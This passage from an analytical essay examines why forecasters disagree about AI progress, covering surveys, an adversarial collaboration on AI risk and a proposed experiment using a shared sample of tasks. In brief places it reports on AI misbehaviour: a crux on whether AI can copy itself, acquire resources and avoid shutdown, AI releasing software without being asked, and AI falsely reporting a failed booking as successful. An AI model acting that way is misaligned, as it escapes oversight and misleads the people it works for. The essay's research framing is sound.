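| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points. Both groups had nine more months of the same public evidence, so the gap would be expected to shrink if they had started with different priors and were slowly converging. The sampling explanation also fits, if superforecasters had followed AI less closely and were catching up. The superforecasters may also have been responding to the evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI, which the institute had published between the two surveys.

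The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 points. The sampling explanation accounts for this more easily, because the public probably saw less than experts did of what AI had learned to do in those nine months. But the survey did not measure what respondents had seen AI do.

Individual forecasters also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised and 11% lowered their estimate by more than a point. Two groups can move closer on average while their members remain as far apart as before. But superforecasters' scepticism about AI was not fixed. In 2022, they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. By 2026, their median date for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts' 2050, though the panel used a different definition and most of its experts were probably different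 people.

The next wave, in May and June, was about risk and showed a similar pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

The wave also shows that forecasts of AI's consequences can depend heavily on forecasts of its abilities. The median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 if it progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. Two people who agree with both figures but expect different progress would therefore disagree about the danger. In the economists' survey, by contrast, the rapid scenario added only about one percentage point to growth, so disagreement about AI progress made little difference to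 growth forecasts.

However, the experts disagreed about what would follow from rapid progress. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything could kill so many people, while others were less confident. Neither group would learn how governments would react from seeing AI do more tasks.

### A year of forecasts with a shared starting point

Forecasters are more likely to agree if they all know the current score on a test. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's results at the end of 2025, with the existing scores in front of them. They did well on most of the tests:

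| Test | Score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

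Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that did well might look dangerous. That mistake was about companies rather than AI.

One-year forecasts for FrontierMath depended heavily on whether people answered before or after a single new result. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%, and the organisers updated the figures they gave to forecasters. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Early and late respondents may have differed in other ways, but a jump this large is difficult to explain without the new result.

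The forecasters were not typical of people who argue about AI, since half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 and 90% expected this by 2040. Those who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate in predicting AI's test scores as those who expected it later, though they tended to predict higher scores, for example on FrontierMath.

People can also predict the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match human workers. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards AGI, and predicting the scores correctly doesn't resolve that disagreement.

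A shared starting point can also lead everyone to make the same error. The forecasters predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even if they had known this and expected revenue to triple, which was towards the high end of their reasoning, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Many were also overconfident. Their ranges were meant to contain the true revenue 80% of the time but did so only 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for the tests.

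### How much a fixed test settles

When groups forecast results on the same test a few months ahead, from the same starting point, most of their disagreement seems to disappear. In the spring of 2026, the expert panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of the year, after learning that the current record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. These forecasts were probably all too low, since METR had already measured a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

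The same people disagreed much more about when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The three groups could not have had different tasks in mind, and their near-term forecasts were almost the same, so they must have disagreed about how the trend would continue.

The experts' two forecasts seem inconsistent. They expected the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, within about eight months, but they expected the increase from 3.4 to eight hours, also about 1.2 doublings, to take three to four years. This may be partly because the figures are medians from separate questions. Still, the experts seem to have based the first forecast on the latest measurements and the second partly on a more general belief that progress would slow down.

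Even on near-term questions, the agreement is mostly between group medians. In 2022, AI specialists and superforecasters answered the same question about the Olympiad result, and the specialists gave it almost four times as much probability. On the expert panel's questions, individual experts' forecasts differed from one another about as much as each expert was uncertain.

Tournaments also favour some tasks over others, because organisers prefer questions they can mark. One forecaster's record shows how much this could matter. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted which of ten tasks AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and in August it reviewed those predictions. AI was well ahead of them in mathematics, having already achieved perfect scores at that summer's Olympiad. Its progress in organising events was roughly as predicted, and it was still far from planning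 a wedding for 100 guests by itself.

Overall, the forecaster judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. A list of only mathematics tasks would have suggested much faster progress, and one of only parties and weddings, progress at the predicted pace. The same person made and checked all ten predictions, so differences in people's priors can't explain this gap between tasks. The forecaster also chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and thought this made them easier for AI. People who agree about the next score on such tests may therefore still disagree about the many kinds of work that nobody has turned into a test.

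## What happened when opponents worked together

Forecasting tournament organisers choose the questions, so participants may never get to argue about what divides them. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views decide together what evidence would bear on their dispute and then try to find it. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published an influential early example in 2001. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about a common mistake in judging probabilities, so they agreed on experiments to test their claims, with Mellers as arbiter. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues still describe the method as one in which opposing scientists design decisive tests together.

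Opponents who work together can gather a lot of new data. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 people in the United States, which tested rival claims about how political ideology affects people's willingness to change their beliefs when they see evidence. But researchers who take part in such projects rarely abandon their theories. In a survey of them, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

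### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of the method on AI risk, because experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after its 2022 tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a version of which later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

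The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew a lot about AI. The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Not all the sceptics thought AI was harmless. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

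For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued in an online forum. Every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change what one of them believed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median sceptic's forecast of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed this to the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, so part of even this small change came from the news.

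Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the gap. The groups might not understand each other's arguments, might expect different events by 2030, might expect different events in the longer run, or might have different general views of the world.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. At the end of the project, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms that group used. This also makes it less likely that the 2022 tournament failed to bring people's views closer only because its participants had argued too little. But a person can summarise an argument accurately without seeing the results that made it convincing to someone else, so good summaries do not rule out the sampling explanation.

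### How to score a crux

To find out whether the groups disagreed about the next few years, participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 promising ones and about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated how likely an event was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers calculated the probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

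They could do this because a person's possible future forecasts have to average to the current one. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant forecasts a 25% chance of catastrophe and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower this forecast to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast has to rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If the average were 28% instead, the participant would already have a reason to forecast 28%.

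A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change a forecast as well as able to change it a lot. The sceptics would have become much more worried if AI had killed people in two separate and increasingly deadly incidents by 2030, but they thought this so unlikely that it was a poor crux. The score therefore averages over both outcomes. When a forecast changes from p to q, the information gained is

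q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)]

In the example, the gain is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.006 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.029 (0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006). Finding out for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would bring an average gain of 0.562, so the crux provides about 5% of that. The median concerned participant's best question also provided roughly 5% of the gain from certainty. The median sceptic's best question provided nearly 10%, though of a much smaller total, because someone who is already almost certain of the answer gains less from learning it.

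Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated which questions, once answered, would bring opponents closer together. The best such question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. They illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, who forecast a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who forecast 22.9%.

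If testers found these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% while Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake's and Yael's combined estimates give a 22% chance that testers would find the abilities. Weighting the two gaps by these odds gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, close to the 21.5 that Rosenberg and colleagues report. The best shared crux they found would therefore remove only about one point of a gap of nearly 23, mainly because Yael's forecast would fall if testers didn't find the abilities.

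Arithmetic partly explains the low scores. A sceptic who forecasts 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever forecasting 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Any two people this far apart would have trouble finding a single question that both expected to settle much of their disagreement. Participants also didn't forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened together, and such a combination could change their views much more.

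### Agreement about programming and mathematics

The sampling explanation suggests that the sceptics expected less of AI because they had seen less of what it could do. But on programming and mathematics they did not expect less:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Concerned forecast of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics' forecast of catastrophe if it happens / if not |
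|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a programming milestone | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| A robot assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 25% / 20% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% | 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
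| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |

These are medians, so the figures in one row may come from different people. The sceptics' median estimate of the likelihood of the mathematical milestone was twice that of the concerned participants. But the sceptics were much more doubtful about robots and about AI acting on its own, so the groups did disagree about some abilities.

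Progress in programming and mathematics also made little difference to their forecasts of catastrophe. If AI reached the mathematical milestone, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried than if AI had not reached it.

### Agreement about powerful AI, but not about what follows

The groups also agreed that by 2100 AI would very likely outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants.

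The sceptics explained this 405-year gap partly by what might happen after someone developed powerful AI. Their median forecast was a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The concerned group's median was 4%. This supports the idea that people disagree about what AI's abilities will lead to, and fits the survey of economists, who expected technologies to spread slowly even if AI advanced rapidly.

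Some of the sceptics' other reasons were about tasks. They expected a "long tail" of important work that AI could not do, as had happened with self-driving cars, and thought that physical skill would take longer to develop than intellectual skill. One sceptic doubted that AI could be so dangerous without major advances in robotics, and added, "maybe because I'm too aware of the foibles of machines". Experience with machines clearly influenced this person's view, but most of it was probably not with AI, so it counts as part of their prior beliefs.

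The groups were much closer over a longer period. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very bad within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore seems to have been about timing.

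### Different ways of reasoning

The fourth possible reason, a general difference in worldview, explains some of this disagreement about timing. The sceptics started from the belief that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group more often started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups knew the history behind both starting points.

The groups also disagreed about how far to trust long chains of argument. Many sceptics thought that a long series of things had to go wrong for humanity to die out. Five independent steps with a 50% chance each would put the chance of extinction at about 3%. Some concerned participants thought that a long series of things had to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five of those, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is about 33% and the chance of extinction about 67%. Both calculations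 are valid, so the disagreement is about whether extinction or survival is the outcome that needs explaining.

Apart from a question about economic growth up to 2070, each group's most informative question was about whether people like its own members had changed their views. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if superforecasters as a group had become much more worried by 2030. The median concerned participant would forecast 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, and 32% if they hadn't. The same news about safety researchers would not change the median sceptic's forecast. This is the lack of trust that can prevent agreement even between people who share a prior, as in the discussion of Aumann's theorem.

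Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants changed their minds so little because they "started with different priors" and got little new evidence from discussion. Asterisk's 2026 essay on why technologists and economists disagree gives much the same explanation for the lack of convergence. But the researchers say they do not know where the differences in worldview came from. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute says personality may play a part, though nobody gave the participants a personality test. The sceptics spent more time on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers also suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

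### What the study could not test

The study is only indirect evidence about disagreement over AI progress. Its main question was whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and people can agree about what AI can do while disagreeing about that risk. It had only 22 participants, who were chosen because they disagreed strongly and could discuss it well. Open Philanthropy funded the study and recommended many of the concerned participants. People who disagree less, or who mainly argue about how useful AI is, might have converged more.

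More importantly for the sampling explanation, participants read essays, questioned experts and debated, but the programme did not have them try AI on each other's kinds of work. If the sceptics and the concerned group had seen AI do different tasks as of March, that was probably still true in June. Their failure to converge therefore doesn't refute the explanation. The groups' similar forecasts for programming and mathematics are stronger evidence against it, but only as an explanation of this dispute.

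The crux scores also depend on people predicting how they would react to events that haven't happened, which they may not be able to do. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about two deadly AI incidents, their median forecast of catastrophe if these happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, lower than the forecasts most of them already held. They also generally expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little, yet some lowered theirs within weeks because policymakers had started to take AI risk seriously. A real event may therefore change people's forecasts more than they predict, or in the opposite direction.

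### Seeing tasks and weighing them

In two other exchanges, opponents discussed AI progress itself. These exchanges are easier to interpret if we separate which tasks people have seen AI do from how much weight they give those tasks.

Suppose two people both know that AI's success rate rose over the past year by 40 percentage points in mathematics and 10 points in errands such as booking travel. One thinks mathematics matters four times as much as errands for what AI will do to the world, and calculates an average gain of 34 points (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10). The other thinks errands matter four times as much as mathematics, and calculates a gain of 16 points (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10).

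These two have already seen the same results, so pooling their records or swapping tasks would not bring them closer, even though from the outside they look just like the technical and the everyday observer. They would have to discuss why one kind of task should count for more. The sampling explanation is about what people have seen, but a weight reflects what someone already believes about how abilities carry over from one task to another, or about which abilities the economy depends on. A disagreement about weights therefore fits the rival explanations better.

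### Two forecasters who discount mathematics

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI published a conversation between two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose AI timelines were among the longest and shortest on its staff. Erdil thought it would be about 35 years before economic growth exceeded 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, and Barnett thought it would be 10 to 15.

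Erdil knew how quickly AI was improving at mathematics and programming, and admitted that he had underestimated its progress in mathematics. But he did not think this mattered much for the economy. He argued that mathematics is only one input into new technology, and that a process with hundreds of bottlenecks will not speed up much if AI removes one of them. He gave more weight to whether AI could carry out simple tasks competently, adapt its plans when circumstances changed and keep working towards a goal. He saw some improvement in these abilities but no clear trend to extrapolate. He gave the example of Claude, which had taken about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had read countless guides to the game and could have told a human player what to do.

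He also had a reason to expect these ordinary abilities to be hard for AI. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much computing power, counting improvements in software, to get from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. Erdil concluded that some people are so much better at chess than others because evolution never optimised people for it. Nearly everyone can pick up objects or use a fork, which suggests that evolution has optimised those abilities and that they will be harder for AI to match. On this view, AI's rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence about how soon it will be able to do most jobs.

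Barnett expected faster growth much sooner than Erdil did, although he had seen the same kind of failure that Erdil was describing. When he tried to get Operator, an OpenAI agent, to do routine tasks on his computer, it went round in circles or failed to find the button for the next page. He also didn't give more weight to mathematics and science than Erdil did. He thought AI's main economic value would come from ordinary work across the economy, not from brilliant scientists in a data centre, since society pays biological researchers only a small fraction of what it spends on labour. He suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a good test for robots.

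Barnett instead emphasised how often forecasters had been surprised. He asked whether Erdil had made his timelines significantly longer at any point in the previous three years. Barnett suggested that if every revision had been in the same direction, Erdil should expect more of them and make the whole change now, because a current forecast should equal the average of possible future forecasts. Erdil replied that he had not revised his views often enough to be sure of a bias. He had been most influenced by the revenue of the leading AI companies, which had grown faster than he predicted. Since late 2023, this and other developments had shortened his estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

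Barnett also distinguished what AI would be able to do from how it would affect the economy. Even if AI were as good as people at everything and cheap to run, he was only 70% to 80% sure that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year. That doubt makes it harder to attribute his shorter timelines to a belief that AI's abilities would have larger effects.

Before he knew much about AI, Erdil would have guessed that growth of 30% a year was about 200 years away. Barnett's early guess was the late 21st century, or perhaps 70 years away. Barnett suggested that they had "started from different priors" and had been updating in the same way ever since, and Erdil thought that might be right. Their estimates fit this explanation reasonably well. Erdil's early estimate was about three times as long as Barnett's, and in 2025 his estimate for 5% growth was still about three times as long. However,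 this comparison relies on rough recollections and uses two different levels of growth.

Since then, AI has improved quickly at some of the work that both men considered important. For example, scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply. Someone who weighs tasks the way Erdil does can now extrapolate a trend for freelance computer work, but not for assembling furniture.

### Opposing camps with the same near-term forecast

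Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* described AI automating AI research and soon far surpassing people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet had. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

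*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025 by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, sets out what they agreed on. They all thought AI could match or beat the best human experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book a flight to London by accident, whereas AI might fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded.

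These forecasts cover both the tasks that impress enthusiasts and those that sceptics like to point out. If the two camps disagreed mainly because each had seen only one kind of task, they should have found something to disagree about in those two days. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the two camps differ over how much a benchmark score reveals about real work. Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI could solve the software problems in a benchmark better than any person and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* team accepts that the gap between benchmarks and useful work is important but thinks it is smaller. They consider some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench for machine learning research, important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

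Suppose AI's score on such a benchmark rises by 50 points. Someone who expects four-fifths of this gain to carry over to real research will predict a 40-point improvement there, while someone who expects a tenth to carry over will predict 5 points. They disagree about how much weight to give the same score. But they can differ this much partly because neither has seen AI do a researcher's whole job for a year. The weight people give a benchmark matters most when they have no direct results from the real work, so a disagreement about weights can also be a disagreement about tasks that nobody has seen AI do.

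The camps also expect different obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a company could develop AI as capable as the best people at virtually everything in a laboratory alone. They think this would require long experience of the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI has fully automated AI research. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan write that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another, which may be why the camps had seemed to disagree about the near future too.

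Their agreement about that future did not last long. Everyone who signed the joint statement thought that AI able to do virtually everything as well as the best people would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that similarly capable AI would arrive before 2028, largely because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

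That estimate matters a great deal to someone who expects automated research to overcome the remaining obstacles, and less to someone who expects those obstacles to be outside the laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan have acknowledged, however, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start to improve itself. In the joint statement, the two camps said they were still working together on measurements that could show in advance which of their predicted futures was approaching.

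## What shared evidence could settle the dispute

People who disagree about AI progress have mostly exchanged arguments. To test directly whether they disagree because they see AI do different tasks, researchers would have to change which tasks people see, keep everything else the same, and check whether people's beliefs change.

### An experiment that swaps tasks

The researchers would start by recruiting about 300 people, half of whom expect AI to progress very quickly and half of whom don't. They should choose people for their views, regardless of their jobs. They need to find out whether the two sides have seen different tasks, among other things, and recruiting enthusiastic programmers and sceptical editors would guarantee that they had.

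Next, participants list the AI systems they have used or heard about, the tasks they saw those systems do, and when. They also estimate how often the best current system succeeds at several named kinds of task and at computer work overall, predict those success rates a year from now, and forecast AI's effect on economic growth and jobs. If the two sides have seen AI do much the same tasks, the sampling explanation already looks unlikely for these people.

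The researchers then divide each side at random into three groups. The own-task group watches AI do the kind of work its members have already seen it do, and the swap group watches it do the other side's kind of work. The common-sample group watches it do tasks chosen at random from a much wider range of work. Everyone sees recordings of the same system, so differences in skill at using AI don't matter.

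Most people can't judge work outside their own field, so experts would have to mark each recording. Participants also wouldn't have time to check everything. *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), found that experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of work for the first time. At that rate, 100 tasks would take more than 180 hours. Participants could examine a few recordings closely and read the experts' verdicts on the rest.

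Afterwards everyone answers the original questions again, first immediately and then three months later. The researchers could also pay participants for accurately predicting how the system will do on further tasks from the common sample, which would give people who feel loyal to one side a reason to say what they really think. Some people will change their minds only because of news about AI during the study, and the researchers can use the own-task group to estimate how much change to expect from this.

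### What each explanation predicts

The table gives rough predictions, based on the earlier models, of the gap between the two sides' estimates of AI's success rate, in percentage points. It assumes that everyone has seen AI do 100 tasks before the experiment and then watches a shared sample of 100 more. For the sampling explanation, the two sides are the technical observer and the everyday observer, and the shared sample is an even mix of their tasks. For the explanation from starting beliefs, the two sides are the optimist and the pessimist, who know AI from the same tasks.

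| Explanation | Before | Own-task group | Common-sample group | Swap group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | 31 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Different starting beliefs | 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Different views of the consequences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the explanation that people see AI do different tasks predicts different results for the three groups. If people disagree only about AI's consequences, the disagreement will appear in their forecasts for growth and jobs instead, and it should stay about the same in every group.

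People probably disagree for more than one reason, and the experiment could estimate how much each reason contributes. Suppose the gap starts at 30 points and ends at 25 in the own-task group and 10 in the swap group. Swapping tasks then narrowed the gap by 15 points more than seeing more of the same tasks did, so differences in tasks account for about half of the original gap.

The model predicts that each side in the common-sample group will move about eight points towards the other. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers need about 98 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this shift. The study therefore uses 300 participants, compared with 22 in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

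A negative result would be harder to interpret. If the two observers had each already seen 1,000 tasks, seeing 100 from the other's mix would only narrow the gap from 32 points to 26. So heavy users of AI might barely change their views even if the sampling explanation is right, and the researchers should check whether people with less experience change theirs more.

### How to build a common sample

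The organisers first have to define the population of tasks, for example all the computer work that US employees finished in October 2026. This definition leaves out a lot, including everything people do at home, but anyone can see what it leaves out.

They then choose how to draw tasks at random. They could pick workers at random and ask what each was doing at a random moment. This favours long tasks, because a nine-hour task is nine times as likely to come up as a one-hour task. Or they could draw from a list of finished tasks, which gives both the same chance. Either method is reasonable, but the first shows how workers divide their time, while the second shows which tasks they finish.

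The organisers also have to keep the AI system, the date and the test setup the same. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

Graders should not know whether a person or an AI did the work, and removing names is not enough to ensure this. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their graders may have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Their graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so several people should judge each piece of work.

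Finally, the organisers publish the results for each type of task, so readers can calculate the overall figure for whatever mix of tasks they care about.

### How many tasks it would take

Suppose AI's true success rate is about 70% and the organisers want an estimate within 5 percentage points of it in 95% of samples. The number of tasks they need is

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323

The 1.96 comes from the choice of 95%. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many tasks, or about 1,290.

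About 320 tasks are enough to estimate one overall success rate but not for a detailed breakdown. Split among ten types, that is 32 tasks each, and the estimate for any one type could easily be 16 points off. If the tasks were split evenly between two types, the technical observer could reweight the results to match their own mix of tasks with a margin of error of about 4 points. The everyday observer's margin would be 7 points, because a success rate near 50% is harder to estimate precisely than one near 90%.

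These margins only allow for bad luck in the draw. More tasks would not correct an unrepresentative list or a lenient grader.

### Where the tasks could come from

No existing source of tasks comes close to a random sample of everything people might want AI to do.

| Source | Main advantage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Official lists of occupational tasks | Cover most paid work | The files, instructions and colleagues that come with a real task, and everything unpaid |
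| Logs of AI use | Show what people really ask for | Work that people never give to AI, and often whether the result was any good |
| Paid freelance projects | Real work at a known price | Work that firms keep in-house, especially if it takes long knowledge of the firm |
| Tasks written by experts | Realistic files and a professional's result to compare with | Work that is hard to write down or share, such as negotiations and confidential cases |

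Official lists of work activities and skills are long. Morris and colleagues mention an American list of 232 work activities and a European list of about 14,000 skills, and point out that anyone who tests only some of the items may struggle to justify the selection. The lists also become outdated as AI changes jobs.

Logs have the opposite problem. Stewart (2026) reports in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has built a tool for exploring metadata from 8.3 million ChatGPT messages. The sample is huge, but graders would also need to see the requests and answers. It also can't include tasks people stopped bringing to ChatGPT after a bad experience, so it can't test a sceptic's complaint that AI is no use for most of their work.

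The Remote Labor Index avoids that problem by using freelance projects, which clients wanted done whether or not AI could do them. But clients can only send freelancers work that makes sense to an outsider.

The best approach is probably to combine these sources. The organisers could use an official list to decide how many tasks of each type to collect, then ask randomly chosen workers for recent examples. OpenAI's GDPval comes fairly close, though experts volunteered their tasks.

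### What GDPval measures

In the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, OpenAI chose the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses, film editors and private detectives, together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn rough notes and screenshots into an illustrated guide to booking members' accommodation.

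Experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the AI's work to be as good or better. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval* gives a best score of about 74%, and in April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for that model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version meant for harder work, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

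This is very fast progress on realistic work, but it doesn't mean that AI could do 85% of these jobs. The tasks come with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut its prompts by more than half and left it to work out the context. The 220 public tasks cover only 14% of the tasks on the official list for these occupations. With only five public tasks per occupation, an AI that succeeds at 70% of lawyers' tasks would have a 17% chance of a perfect score on the law tasks.

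The two sides should also agree on a pass mark before they see any results. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated Epoch's test of AI on its own staff's work, using newer systems. None of the six models met the standard for an employee, although much weaker models had matched or beaten professionals in most of GDPval's comparisons. In Epoch's test, the models had to gather the context themselves, and their work had to be good enough to use without changes. An enthusiast could therefore cite GDPval against a sceptic who cites Epoch's test.

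GDPval also shows how hard it is to keep a series of results going. For OpenAI's next family of models, released in July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave scores on GDPval-AA, a version adapted by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. This version uses Elo ratings, which rank models against each other and so can't be compared with the 84.9%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor on GDPval-AA, so the older model would win about 56% of their comparisons. OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score for Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GDPval-AA from its main index. There may be good reasons for each of these decisions, but they leave readers with results that other people selected, so organisers of a common sample should commit to publishing every round.

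### No mix of tasks is neutral

The most serious objection to a common sample is that nobody can say which population of tasks it should represent. Organisers could weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, the wages paid for them, their strategic importance or the number of people who use AI for them. Each weighting produces a different estimate of how good AI is, so whoever chooses the weights can influence the result.

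Benchmark builders already disagree about which tasks to test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from the official list of occupations, as GDPval does. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so they test those. The best model scored 12% on their benchmark at the start of November 2026, about six months after GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval.

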